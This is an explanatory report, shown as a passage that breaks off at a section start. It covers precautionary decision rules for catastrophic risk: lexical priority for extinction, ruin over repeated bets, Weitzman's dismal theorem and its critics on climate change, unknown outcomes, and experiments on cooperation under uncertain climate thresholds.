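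Defining catastrophe sharply does not remove the problem, because probabilities also vary by degrees. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up at CERN in 2008, some critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. They were almost certainly wrong. But Stefánsson doubts that CERN could be completely certain of this, and under the lexical rule any chance of extinction would have ruled out the experiment, however valuable it was. Ignoring every chance below some cut-off brings back the oversensitivity that Beckstead and Thomas found, since one more professor's dissent might push the estimate just past the cut-off and make a permissible project forbidden. If the cut-off is vague, the government's preferences can again form a circle. It accepts each of a series of offers that add a little to both national income and the chance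 of extinction, yet prefers its starting point to the final result.

Smith proposes ignoring sufficiently abnormal risks, and measures abnormality separately from probability. Stefánsson had objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that the measure of abnormality is precise enough to produce the same sudden jump.

If every option carries some chance of extinction, the rule doesn't exclude any of them simply for being risky. But the government must still choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction, however small the difference and whatever the sacrifice. Stefánsson notes that for extinction, the rule amounts to Bostrom's Maxipok.

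### A useful approximation?

Bartha and DesRoches argue that governments sometimes have to act when neither the probabilities nor the values are definite enough for an expected-value calculation, and that the lexical rule then gives a simple and clear reason for precaution. Their argument does not depend on catastrophes really having this absolute priority. Steel and Bartha similarly call the rule a "sufficiently good approximation", likely to give better results in practice than a model that requires precise probabilities, and add that any practical model leaves out some unlikely events. Stefánsson accepts much of this. The troublesome examples assume unrealistically exact predictions, and a government short of time and information may well do better with the lexical rule than with a calculation it cannot carry out.

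How good the approximation is depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a lockdown causes a loss of 1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. By expected value, it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cause a loss of more than 100. If the government knows only that this loss is between 1,000 and 100,000, it can safely follow the lexical rule, because the lockdown is worthwhile throughout that range. But if the lockdown lowers the chance by only one in a million, the loss would have to exceed a million, and the lexical rule gives the wrong answer throughout the range. So the rule works well for measures that clearly reduce the danger and do moderate harm, but it is unreliable for measures that do great harm and hardly reduce the danger. The government needs at least a rough idea of the loss from a catastrophe to know which kind of measure it is considering.

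### Is extinction a yes-or-no outcome?

Stefánsson concedes that some catastrophes may not come in degrees. A species either dies out or does not, and extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction. If so, the problem about the 10,000th patient would not arise, although the problem about tiny probabilities would remain. But in a footnote, he wonders whether any catastrophe is truly yes-or-no. A referee had suggested that the difference between extinction and survival might come down to how many people ever live, which is a matter of degree.

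The doubt seems serious. If all but a few hundred people died and the survivors lasted only another century, humanity would have delayed extinction but lost nearly as much as if everyone had died at once. A rule that allowed trade-offs for the first outcome but not the second would give a great deal of importance to the survival of those few hundred people.

The wider category of existential catastrophe does have degrees, since Greaves defines it by the fraction of the future's expected value that is destroyed. If the threshold were 50%, a government following the lexical rule could accept some risk of losing 49.9% of that value in exchange for economic growth, but no additional risk of losing 50%, however large the gain. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point would then raise the same problem as one extra patient.

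### Small risks taken many times

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a similar rule by a different route. They begin with what insurers call ruin. A gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table, so a long run of good bets is no use after one ruinous one. If each bet carries a chance p of ruin, and the bets are independent, the chance of being ruined at some point in n bets is

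1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1% and n is 100, the chance of surviving every bet is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of ruin is about 63%. After 500 bets, it is over 99%. Each bet may look reasonable by itself, but if it is reasonable to take once, it is reasonable to take again. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, dated 26 January 2020, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb applied this rule to the new coronavirus. They thought humanity would very likely survive any single pandemic, but would certainly die out eventually if it kept exposing itself to them. They also expected early estimates of the virus's spread and death rate to be too low. They therefore called for immediate restrictions on movement, while little was known about the virus, and argued that the short-term cost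 was small compared with eventually losing everything.

The formula is correct, and it is a good reason to judge a series of risks together. A government that approves a hundred 1% risks separately may never notice that it has accepted a 63% risk overall. The formula is also a reason to keep p low, but it does not show that doing so should have absolute priority. Lowering p from 1% to 0.1% reduces the chance of ruin over a hundred bets from 63% to about 10%, and lowering it to 0.01% reduces that chance to about 1%. A society can weigh these reductions against what it would have to give up to achieve them.

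The argument from certainty makes it harder to see why lowering p is worthwhile, because if the bets go on for ever, ruin is certain at any constant p above zero. Lowering p from 1% to one in a million still extends humanity's expected survival from about a hundred bets to about a million, which is a very large but finite difference. Ruin is not certain if the bets stop or p falls fast enough. A one-in-a-million risk taken only once carries a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, and if p starts at 1% and halves with each bet, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2%, however long the series.

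Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever and its harm is therefore infinite. This argument has the same faults as Schell's, and they apply it inconsistently. They describe a rise in the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ as not really worrying, though if the loss were infinite, the expected loss would be infinite at either probability. Setting aside such small risks is sensible, but it means that their principle needs a cut-off and is open to Stefánsson's objection.

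They do limit the principle to harms that can spread through a whole system. They consider ordinary risk management enough for road accidents and for small amounts of nuclear power, but not for genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably. The distinction helps identify the dangers that deserve the most attention, but it leaves open how much anyone should give up to make a small chance of one of them slightly smaller.

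### How much trading a precautionary rule can allow

Many defenders of the precautionary principle want a compromise that gives catastrophes special weight but permits some trade-offs. In 2006, Peterson proved two theorems that make such a compromise look difficult. Stewart (2024) explains and extends both theorems in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

Peterson's first theorem concerns a strong version of the principle. Under this version, we should choose whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, and options that are equally likely to do so are equally good. Suppose two lockdown policies each leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, but the first is more likely to be followed by a quick economic recovery. The first is surely better, because it makes a bad result less likely and everything else is the same. But the principle ranks the two policies as equal, so it contradicts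 the idea that making a bad result less likely, with all else the same, makes an option better. The theorem doesn't apply to the lexical rule, which uses ordinary benefits to break ties.

The second theorem uses a much weaker principle, which applies only when the catastrophes are equally bad, their chances are not negligible and one option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Peterson showed that, given some standard assumptions about rational preference, even this principle conflicts with a modest trade-off principle, on which a better chance of a good ordinary outcome can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

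Critics replied that Peterson had assumed too much. In the hardest cases, people may be unable to say which of two events is more likely, or whether one outcome is better than another. Stewart's versions of the theorems allow for both kinds of gap and drop several of Peterson's other assumptions. The second theorem needs the trade-off principle to apply only once. The precautionary principle fails if, in a single pair of options of the right kind, the option with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable. The two principles come close to contradicting each other directly, since one forbids what the other allows, so the theorem does not show that precaution is irrational. Defenders of the lexical rule remain consistent by rejecting the trade-off. But the theorem does show that uncertainty about values and probabilities is not enough to reconcile the two principles.

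Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, examines two ways of softening the rule. A government could ignore small differences in catastrophic risk, but then its preferences become non-transitive, given a weak principle about trade-offs. Or it could ignore all risks below a certain level, but then it can no longer judge policies or products one by one. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk below 0.1% and approves twenty chemicals, each with an independent 0.09% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, which the regulator might not have accepted. To avoid this, it would have to evaluate every product it will ever consider in a single decision, which nobody can do.

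Drawing on the philosopher Isaac Levi, Stewart suggests reversing the order, so that trade-offs come first and precaution second. When the evidence supports a range of probabilities, the government first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the range. It then uses a more cautious rule to choose among them.

Suppose that staying open brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well and a loss of 99 in a catastrophe, while locking down scores 0. The break-even probability is then 1%. If experts put the chance of catastrophe anywhere between 0.1% and 3%, staying open is better on the low estimates and locking down is better on the high ones. Both options therefore pass the first step, and the cautious rule selects the lockdown. If the loss were only 9, the break-even probability would be 10%, and staying open would be better on every estimate. If the loss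 were 9,999, the break-even probability would be 0.01%, and locking down would be better on every estimate. The cautious rule affects the choice only for intermediate losses, so a government using this method has to take the size of the loss into account.

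## Extreme climate change: when no limit can be put on the loss

Economists usually judge climate policy by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the damage the cuts would prevent. In the 2000s, they argued much about which interest rate to use when valuing damage centuries ahead. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that a small chance of an extreme outcome could matter more than the interest rate, and could even dominate the calculation, because nobody can set an upper limit on the damage. He called the mathematical result behind this the "dismal theorem".

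Schell treated extinction as a single infinite loss. In Weitzman's model, every possible loss is finite, but a larger one is always possible, and the probabilities fall too slowly as the losses grow for the expected loss to be finite.

### How much warming, and how much damage

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, thought it likely to be between 2°C and 4.5°C but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman combined 22 studies and estimated about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C. Warming might also release methane and carbon dioxide from frozen soils and the seabed, which would cause further warming. Allowing for this, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures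 "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that nobody could do much better.

People know even less about the damage. DICE, a well-known model by the economist William Nordhaus, has a formula that reduces world output by 19% at 10°C of warming. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) calculates that, with this reduction, an economy growing at 2% a year would produce 44 times today's output after two centuries instead of 55 times, as if it had grown at 1.9% a year. Nordhaus never meant the formula for such high temperatures. Weitzman cites an estimate that, with 11°C or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would be living in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person within about six hours.

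### When the worst case matters

A simple example shows how the worst case can control the average. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−a), for every x above 1. The number a determines how quickly large losses become unlikely. The chance of a loss above 100 is one in ten if a is 0.5, but one in 10,000 if a is 2. Suppose also that no loss can exceed some worst case D, such as extinction, so that anything that would have been worse counts as D. The expected loss is then

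1 + ∫ x^(−a) dx, with x running from 1 to D.

This equals 2√D − 1 when a is 0.5, 1 + ln D when a is 1, and 2 − 1/D when a is 2.

| Worst possible loss D | Expected loss, a = 0.5 | Expected loss, a = 1 | Expected loss, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 5.6 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 10.2 | 1.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 14.8 | 1.999999 |

If a is 2, a government hardly needs to know D, the size of the worst-case loss, because the expected loss stays near 2. If a is 0.5, making the worst case a hundred times worse makes the expected loss about ten times larger. With a at 0.5 and D at a million, the worst case has a probability of only one in a thousand but accounts for half of the expected loss. The expected loss grows without limit as D grows if a is 1 or less, but not if a is greater than 1.

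Suppose a risky step brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well and a loss drawn from this distribution if it doesn't. With a at 0.5, the break-even probability is 5%, 0.5% or 0.05% for the three values of D, but with a at 2 it is about a third for all three.

Economists usually call a tail fat if its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, which is true for every value of a in the table. A tail that is fat in this sense makes the worst case important only if the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

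Ordinary evidence may not reveal how fat the tail is. Weitzman compared a fat-tailed forecast of climate sensitivity with a thin-tailed one, the bell curve. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% under the fat-tailed forecast and less than one in a million under the bell curve.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and C is consumption at the later date, after subtracting all damage from climate change. The benefit that people get from it, their utility, is

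U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η).

Here η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike risk. Weitzman took 2 as a plausible value. The benefit from a little extra consumption is C^(−η) per unit. With η at 2, that benefit is four times as large for people with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as large for people with 1% of it.

How much would people give up today for one extra unit of consumption that is sure to arrive in the future? The answer is

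E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)],

where E is the average over all possible futures, M is the value of the extra unit in one of them, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later benefits. If terrible futures are likely enough, E[M] is large, because the extra unit would be worth so much in them.

The next step describes what people know about C. Weitzman assumed that

ln C = μ + sZ,

where ln C is the growth of consumption between the two dates (as a logarithm), μ is its average, and Z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1. The scale s determines how far the outcome can stray from the average. It plays a part like that of climate sensitivity, because it multiplies the shock.

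If people knew s, and Z followed a bell curve, E[M] would be finite:

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

With η at 2, β at 1 and μ at 0, this is exp(2s²). It equals about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3.

But people have to estimate s from limited data. Weitzman imagined that they have n observations, which could be the results of n scientific and economic studies. Before seeing the data, they give each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), so a larger k means that they find large values less plausible. They then revise these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. For large s, the revised weights fall roughly as

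s^(−(n+k)).

More data make the weights fall faster, but still only as a power of s, while exp(2s²) grows faster than any power. The average over all values of s is therefore infinite, however many observations people have. Mixing thin-tailed bell curves of unknown width gives a forecast with a fat tail. Weitzman's explanation is that past data are informative about common outcomes but contain very few extreme ones. He showed that the result also holds without a bell curve or this particular utility function, as long as people's relative risk aversion never falls towards zero.

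However, the infinity comes from strange futures. If n + k is 100, exp(2s²) grows faster than the weights shrink only once s passes about 5. At that value, an outcome one standard deviation below average leaves people with less than 1% of today's consumption. They would presumably starve before the formula's more extreme outcomes happened.

### A floor that makes the sum finite

Weitzman therefore added a floor F, the lowest level of consumption at which people can survive. He linked it to λ, a number based on how much extra consumption people would want in return for accepting a small risk of death. If λ is 100, a person would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for 1% more consumption. The formula is

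F = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)),

or simply 1/(1 + λ) when η is 2. Setting λ at 100, a rough figure for one human life, puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. For the survival of civilisation λ should presumably be much higher, and at 1,000 the floor is 0.1%.

Below the floor, the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising. With β at 1, it can reach about 10,000 if λ is 100 and about a million if λ is 1,000. E[M] is now finite, but under the dismal theorem it grows without limit as λ grows, for any n and k. If λ stays fixed while the data accumulate, E[M] approaches its true value instead. The result therefore depends on how much people know compared with how highly they value survival. Weitzman admitted that the floor was "ad hoc" and defended it only as better than the alternatives. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) still describes it that way.

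A floor makes the sum finite, but the sum may still be very large. In the example with a at 0.5, treating extinction as a loss of a million made the expected loss 1,999. Weitzman gave a rough illustration in money. Americans' choices about small risks of death imply a value of about $10 million per life, or 200 years of average income. Suppose greenhouse gases rise to the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and that this brings a one-in-twenty chance of at least 10°C of warming. If such warming would mean the death of humanity, each person should be willing to pay

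200 × 1/20 = 10 years' income

to avoid it. Weitzman called the example "extraordinarily nonrobust". Because the deaths would come centuries later, people might pay less, but because humanity as a whole would die, they might pay considerably more.

The shape of the tail matters as much as the value of survival. Weitzman's thin-tailed forecast gives a chance of 0.64% at 800 parts per million, which reduces the payment from ten years' income to about fifteen months'. At 600 parts per million, the same calculation gives nearly four years' income with the fat tail and less than one day's with the thin one.

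### Nordhaus and the asteroid

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the idea that consumption near zero could be infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid might strike the Earth, and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function and no floor, we should spend the money even if the chance of a strike were 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻²⁰ or 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus found this unrealistic, and preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. If the loss is finite and the probability is 10⁻¹⁰, deflecting the asteroid is worth $10 trillion only if the strike would cost at least $10²³, about a billion years of world output at $100 trillion a year.

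Nordhaus also doubted that the tail was fat enough. He examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The worst, during Liberia's wars, was 89%. He calculated from how quickly deeper falls became rarer that the theorem would apply only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, which seemed higher than is normally observed. But for falls of more than 70% he estimated a fatter tail, with a much wider margin of error. And when one country's economy collapses, other countries can still trade with it and send aid, so a collapse of the whole world economy might be worse in ways that these data don't show.

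Nordhaus also found a statistical fault in Weitzman's temperature estimates. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from the 22 studies, which is correct only if all of them used the same data. Suppose one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their limits gives the small study as much influence as the large one, and the result is more than fifteen times too high. Nordhaus proposed an upper limit of about 12°C on climate sensitivity, using 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice. Weitzman had already answered this kind of proposal by arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage the highest possible temperature would do.

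The most important criticism may be that the theorem does not include any policies. E[M] is the value of a unit of consumption that is certain to arrive, even in the worst future, and no real policy can guarantee such a unit. Nordhaus pointed out that if nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, the harm they might do would be irrelevant to the decision.

The same is true in the example where a is 0.5. A policy that prevents every loss below 100, but no larger ones, lowers the expected loss by 9 whether the worst case is 100 or a million. A policy that reduces the chance of every loss by a tenth lowers the expected loss by about 2 if the worst case is 100 and by about 200 if it is a million. So an unlimited worst case is a reason to spend more on a policy only if the policy makes that worst case less likely.

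Cutting emissions seems to be such a policy. In Weitzman's fat-tailed forecast, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 800 lowers the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 4.8% to 0.83%.

### A thin tail can justify more action

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted that there were good reasons to expect a fat tail. But he argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) that whether the tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine how much to do about climate change.

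In Pindyck's model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), a loss of 91% at 10°C. With η at 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption is (1 + T)². Pindyck compared a thin-tailed forecast with a fat-tailed one, each giving roughly a 10% chance of warming of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed forecast and 4.1% in the fat-tailed one. If the value of an extra unit has no upper limit, its average is 13 under the thin-tailed forecast and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

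Now suppose that the value stops rising at some temperature because things are then about as bad as they can get. If that temperature is 15°C, Pindyck's formulas give an average of 13.0 for the thin tail and 17.0 for the fat one. If it is 5°C, they give 10.4 for the thin tail and 7.9 for the fat one. The thin-tailed forecast has a higher chance of moderately severe warming (22% for at least 3°C, compared with 16% for the fat-tailed forecast). If 5°C is already about as bad as 15°C, these moderate temperatures affect the average more than the extreme ones do.

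Pindyck's limit works much like the bounded scales of value that Beckstead and Thomas examined, and someone has to decide where to put it. The choice between 5°C and 15°C reverses the ranking of the two forecasts. But if warming above 10°C would clearly be catastrophic and has a significant probability, Pindyck thought we should act quickly, without a complicated analysis.

He also noted that climate change competes for money with other possible catastrophes. If there were twelve of them, and people would pay 10% of national income to avoid each one by itself, the total would be 120% of national income, so they would have to pay less for each. In a separate analysis, *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2012) fitted thin-tailed distributions to published estimates of warming and its economic effects. Willingness to pay was generally below 2%, which supports moderate cuts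 in emissions, but extreme assumptions or a substantial shift in the temperature distribution could raise it.

### Weitzman's reply

In the 2011 paper, Weitzman called infinity a "side show". Critics could easily remove it with a floor, a cap or a thinner tail, but the recommended policy would then depend heavily on the details of the one they chose, and they had little evidence for choosing one over another. He wanted economists to report how their results change with different assumptions about extreme damage, and to present those results with less confidence. He also favoured deeper cuts in emissions than the usual models recommended, as insurance against the worst outcomes.

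In reply to those who found a thin tail just as plausible, Weitzman asked readers to imagine a policy maker who gives each view a 50% chance of being right. With D at 10,000 in the earlier example, the expected loss is 199 if a is 0.5 and about 2 if a is 2. The average is about 100, so policy should lean strongly towards the fat-tail view.

The argument becomes less convincing when the fat tail is improbable. If the policy maker gives it only a 1% chance and D is a million, the expected loss is still about 22, eleven times what it would be with the thin tail alone. Anyone could increase the expected loss by imagining a worse worst case. This is the fanaticism that Beckstead and Thomas described. Weitzman's argument is stronger for climate change because the physical cause is known and measurements show that carbon dioxide has risen far above its range over the previous 800,000 years. He accepted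 that a handful of other threats, including pandemics and asteroids, might each deserve a rough calculation.

The extreme temperatures would also take centuries to arrive. Stand Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails* describes research on how the ocean's enormous capacity to absorb heat affects the economic importance of the tail. But people could make extreme warming very hard to avoid long before they felt it, because carbon dioxide levels fall slowly even after emissions stop. By the estimates Weitzman used, if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be at about 650 after a century and about 500 after a thousand years.

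Economists have not settled the problem. In 2026, British experts criticised the economic analysis that governments and investors use for climate risk. Their lead author complained that current models "assume the future will behave like the past" (Common Dreams, 2026).

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Weitzman's calculation requires a range of possible outcomes, even if their probabilities are very uncertain. Some outcomes may be missing from that range, as nuclear winter was until the early 1980s.

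Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, considered a choice between an option whose consequences people understand well and one that might bring surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will underestimate the harm from the poorly understood option. Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 5 and its known risks have an expected harm of 3. It seems worthwhile, but if outcomes that nobody has listed would add another 4, the total expected harm is 7, which exceeds the benefit.

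People cannot include the 4 in their calculation, because they do not know what the missing outcomes are. But if they have repeatedly discovered possibilities they had overlooked, they have good reason to think they are overlooking some now. Grant and Quiggin therefore interpret the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb that corrects a bias towards poorly understood risks. Judged only by the known outcomes, such a rule can never improve a decision, so it makes sense only for people who believe their list of outcomes is incomplete.

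Under the strong form of Grant and Quiggin's rule, people should avoid any course of action that could bring an unfavourable surprise. They acknowledge that this can be too cautious. Their modified form permits such a course if it includes a fallback option that limits the damage. A government could then allow an experiment that it can stop in time, but not one whose effects would continue after the experiment ended. Carbon dioxide is difficult to fit into the modified rule because it stays in the air for so long.

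Much depends on whether surprises really are worse on one side. Someone might discover a cheap source of clean energy, which would be a pleasant surprise for a society that had delayed its emissions cuts. Some methods of reducing the danger could also go wrong unexpectedly. Weitzman mentions that buried carbon dioxide might escape.

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (November 2026), Dominitz and Manski represent everything that people have left off the list of possible states as a single "residual state". They give it a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. This weight is not a probability, and the weights of all the states need not add up to one. Since nobody can know how well each policy would do in the residual state, the decision maker sets a lower and an upper bound on the difference in how well the policies would do.

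Suppose a government is choosing between gradual and rapid cuts in emissions, and has listed two possible states of the world, each with a weight of 1. Gradual cuts are better by 30 in one state and rapid cuts are better by 20 in the other, so gradual cuts are ahead by 10. The government then adds a residual state with a weight of 0.1, in which it assumes rapid cuts would be better by between 20 and 500. After weighting, that advantage is between 2 and 50. Since this could be less or more than 10, the totals do not settle the choice. If the lower bound were 150 instead of 20, the weighted advantage would be at least 15, and rapid cuts would be better overall.

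The government could instead use minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy in the same state. The largest regret for rapid cuts is 30. The largest regret for gradual cuts is 20 in the listed states but 500 × 0.1 = 50 in the residual state, so the government chooses rapid cuts. If it had set the upper bound at 200 instead of 500, the regret for gradual cuts in the residual state would have been 200 × 0.1 = 20, and it would have chosen gradual cuts.

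The two cases differ only in the government's assumption about how much worse gradual cuts could turn out in a situation that nobody has described. Dominitz and Manski show that the case for precaution depends in general on such bounds, as well as on the weight of the residual state and the rule for choosing. Someone who recommends precaution because of unknown dangers therefore still has to make an assumption about how large the loss could be.

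## Threshold experiments: unknown damage compared with an unknown danger point

So far, this report has considered a single government weighing the size of the loss against the cost of precaution. But avoiding extreme climate change takes many countries, and each would prefer the others to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported an experiment with groups facing this problem. The groups managed well when they did not know how much damage lay beyond a threshold, but nearly always failed when they did not know where the threshold was.

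### The 2012 experiment

The 400 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, and the €1 chips represented an expensive technology such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost money.

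Before buying, the players each proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. In some versions the threshold or the loss was uncertain, and every value in the range was equally likely.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Mean chips bought by a group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | All 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
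| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | Catastrophe certain in 9 groups, 93% likely in the other |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | Catastrophe certain in 7 groups, at least 80% likely in the other 3 |

Groups did no worse when they didn't know how large the damage would be. Groups that didn't know the threshold bought about half as many chips as groups that knew it, although they needed 200 to be sure of safety.

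### Why a known threshold holds a group together

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and every player buys 15, ten cheap and five expensive, for €6 in total. A player who buys none saves the €6 and gives up the €0.75 the chips would have returned, for a net gain of €5.25. But the group then has only 135 chips, so it misses the threshold and the player loses €15. Holding back makes sense only if the loss is less than €5.25 per player.

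An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing their own choice alone. Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium here, because one player can buy at most 20 chips, which is too few to save the group. Each student began with €31, including €20 that they could not spend on chips. They would each have left with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. The players therefore only had to agree on the better equilibrium, which is much easier than persuading people to act against their own interests. Agreeing is easier if players can talk. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) discusses an earlier game with a known threshold in which players could not communicate, and only half the groups succeeded.

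This also explains why unknown damage made no difference. Every loss between €10 and €20 is above €5.25, so a player would regret having let the group down whatever the loss turned out to be. In Barrett's theory, countries that care only about average results replace the loss with the expected loss, and everything else stays the same.

The finding would not hold for every range of losses. If the loss could have been anything from €0 to €10, the expected loss would have been €5, and players who cared only about their average payoff would have done slightly better by holding back. So a group can ignore uncertainty about the size of the loss only if it knows that the loss is large enough.

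### Why an unknown threshold pulls it apart

If the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Because the catastrophe would cost each player €15, that reduction is worth €0.15 to each of them, and each also receives €0.05 for every chip bought. An expensive chip therefore costs €1 and returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. Each player earns more by leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though the group earns the most if everyone buys all 20 of their chips.

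If the group buys no expensive chips, it can buy at most 100 cheap ones, which do not reduce the chance of catastrophe. A cheap chip then costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so selfish players would buy nothing. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each player does better by not buying even though everyone would gain if all of them bought.

The students did somewhat better than the theory predicted. With the loss fixed at €15, they bought 7.7 chips each on average, and most bought either none or ten. But they had pledged an average of 15.8, and only 18% kept their pledges, compared with 98% when the threshold was known. Many players knew what safety required, since the most common proposal for the group was 200 chips. Barrett's theory predicts that an unknown threshold can create this gap, with countries wanting to do more collectively but doing less when each acts alone.

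### When the size of the loss matters again

A large enough loss would change this. If each player stands to lose L euros, a dear chip returns

0.05 + L/100

to its buyer. This covers the €1 price once L reaches €95. From that point on, if the others are buying enough chips to make the group safe, each player has a selfish reason to do the same. No student in the experiment could have lost €95, which is more than three times the €31 that each of them had.

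The loss that makes safety worthwhile for the group is much smaller. With the threshold known to be 150, the group gains by avoiding catastrophe if the loss is above €2.50 per person, and cooperation can sustain itself if the loss is above €5.25. When the threshold is unknown but lies between 100 and 200, the corresponding losses are €5 and €95. Between these amounts, the group would be better off removing all the danger, but each member does better by contributing less. Raising the loss from €10 to €20 makes no difference because both amounts are inside this range.

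Barrett's model of climate treaties has the same feature. In one example, 20 identical countries must cut emissions by 600 units in total, and the cost to each country rises with the square of its cuts. Avoiding catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the loss to each country is at least 50, and a treaty can sustain itself if the loss is at least 420.5.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 550 to 650. Removing all the danger is worthwhile for the group if the loss, L, is at least 78. But each country would have to cut 32.5 units, and the last unit would cost it 32.5 while returning only 1 + L/100. Each country would therefore gain by cutting less unless the loss were at least 3,150. Barrett's table gives 9,923, but the payoffs imply 3,150 for a country making this choice. On either figure, modest uncertainty about the threshold makes the necessary loss many times larger.

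Barrett assumed that each further unit of damage is equally bad, and found that fat tails in the probability distribution for the threshold then made little difference. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected loss has no limit, so every country would have reason to keep spending on emissions cuts whatever the others did, and countries would not need a treaty to coordinate them. In theory, then, a very large loss can solve the problem of cooperation, but only if each government believes the loss is possible and acts on that belief.

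### How precisely people need to know the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges. They kept the loss at €15 and the average threshold at 150, recruited 300 more students, and compared them with 200 from the earlier experiment. The theory predicts that cooperation can sustain itself if the width of the range, in chips, is no more than

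loss / (price of a dear chip − what it pays its buyer) = 15 / 0.95 = 15.8.

The same formula gives the loss that each range would require.

| Possible thresholds | Loss needed per player | Mean chips bought by a group | Result with a loss of €15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €9.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 groups safe, the others 30% to 80% likely to be |
| 140 to 160 | €19 | 117.4 | Catastrophe in all 10 groups |
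| 135 to 165 | €28.50 | 112.9 | Catastrophe in all 10 groups |
| 100 to 200 | €95 | 77.2 | Catastrophe certain in 9 groups, 93% likely in the other |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 turned frequent success into complete failure. Students facing the 20-chip range still proposed about 161 chips on average, so they had not misunderstood the danger.

The dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €30, the line would be at 31.6 chips, and all the ranges in the table except the widest would fall on the safe side. So the size of the loss determines how precisely scientists would need to locate a threshold before countries had enough reason to cooperate. For the polar ice sheets, Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the threshold lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. On their model, countries might agree that 350 was the only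 safe level and still go past 550.

### When nobody knows the odds

The students knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. With real thresholds, people often do not know the odds, which economists call ambiguity. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) studied ambiguity with groups of six. Each player had €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.

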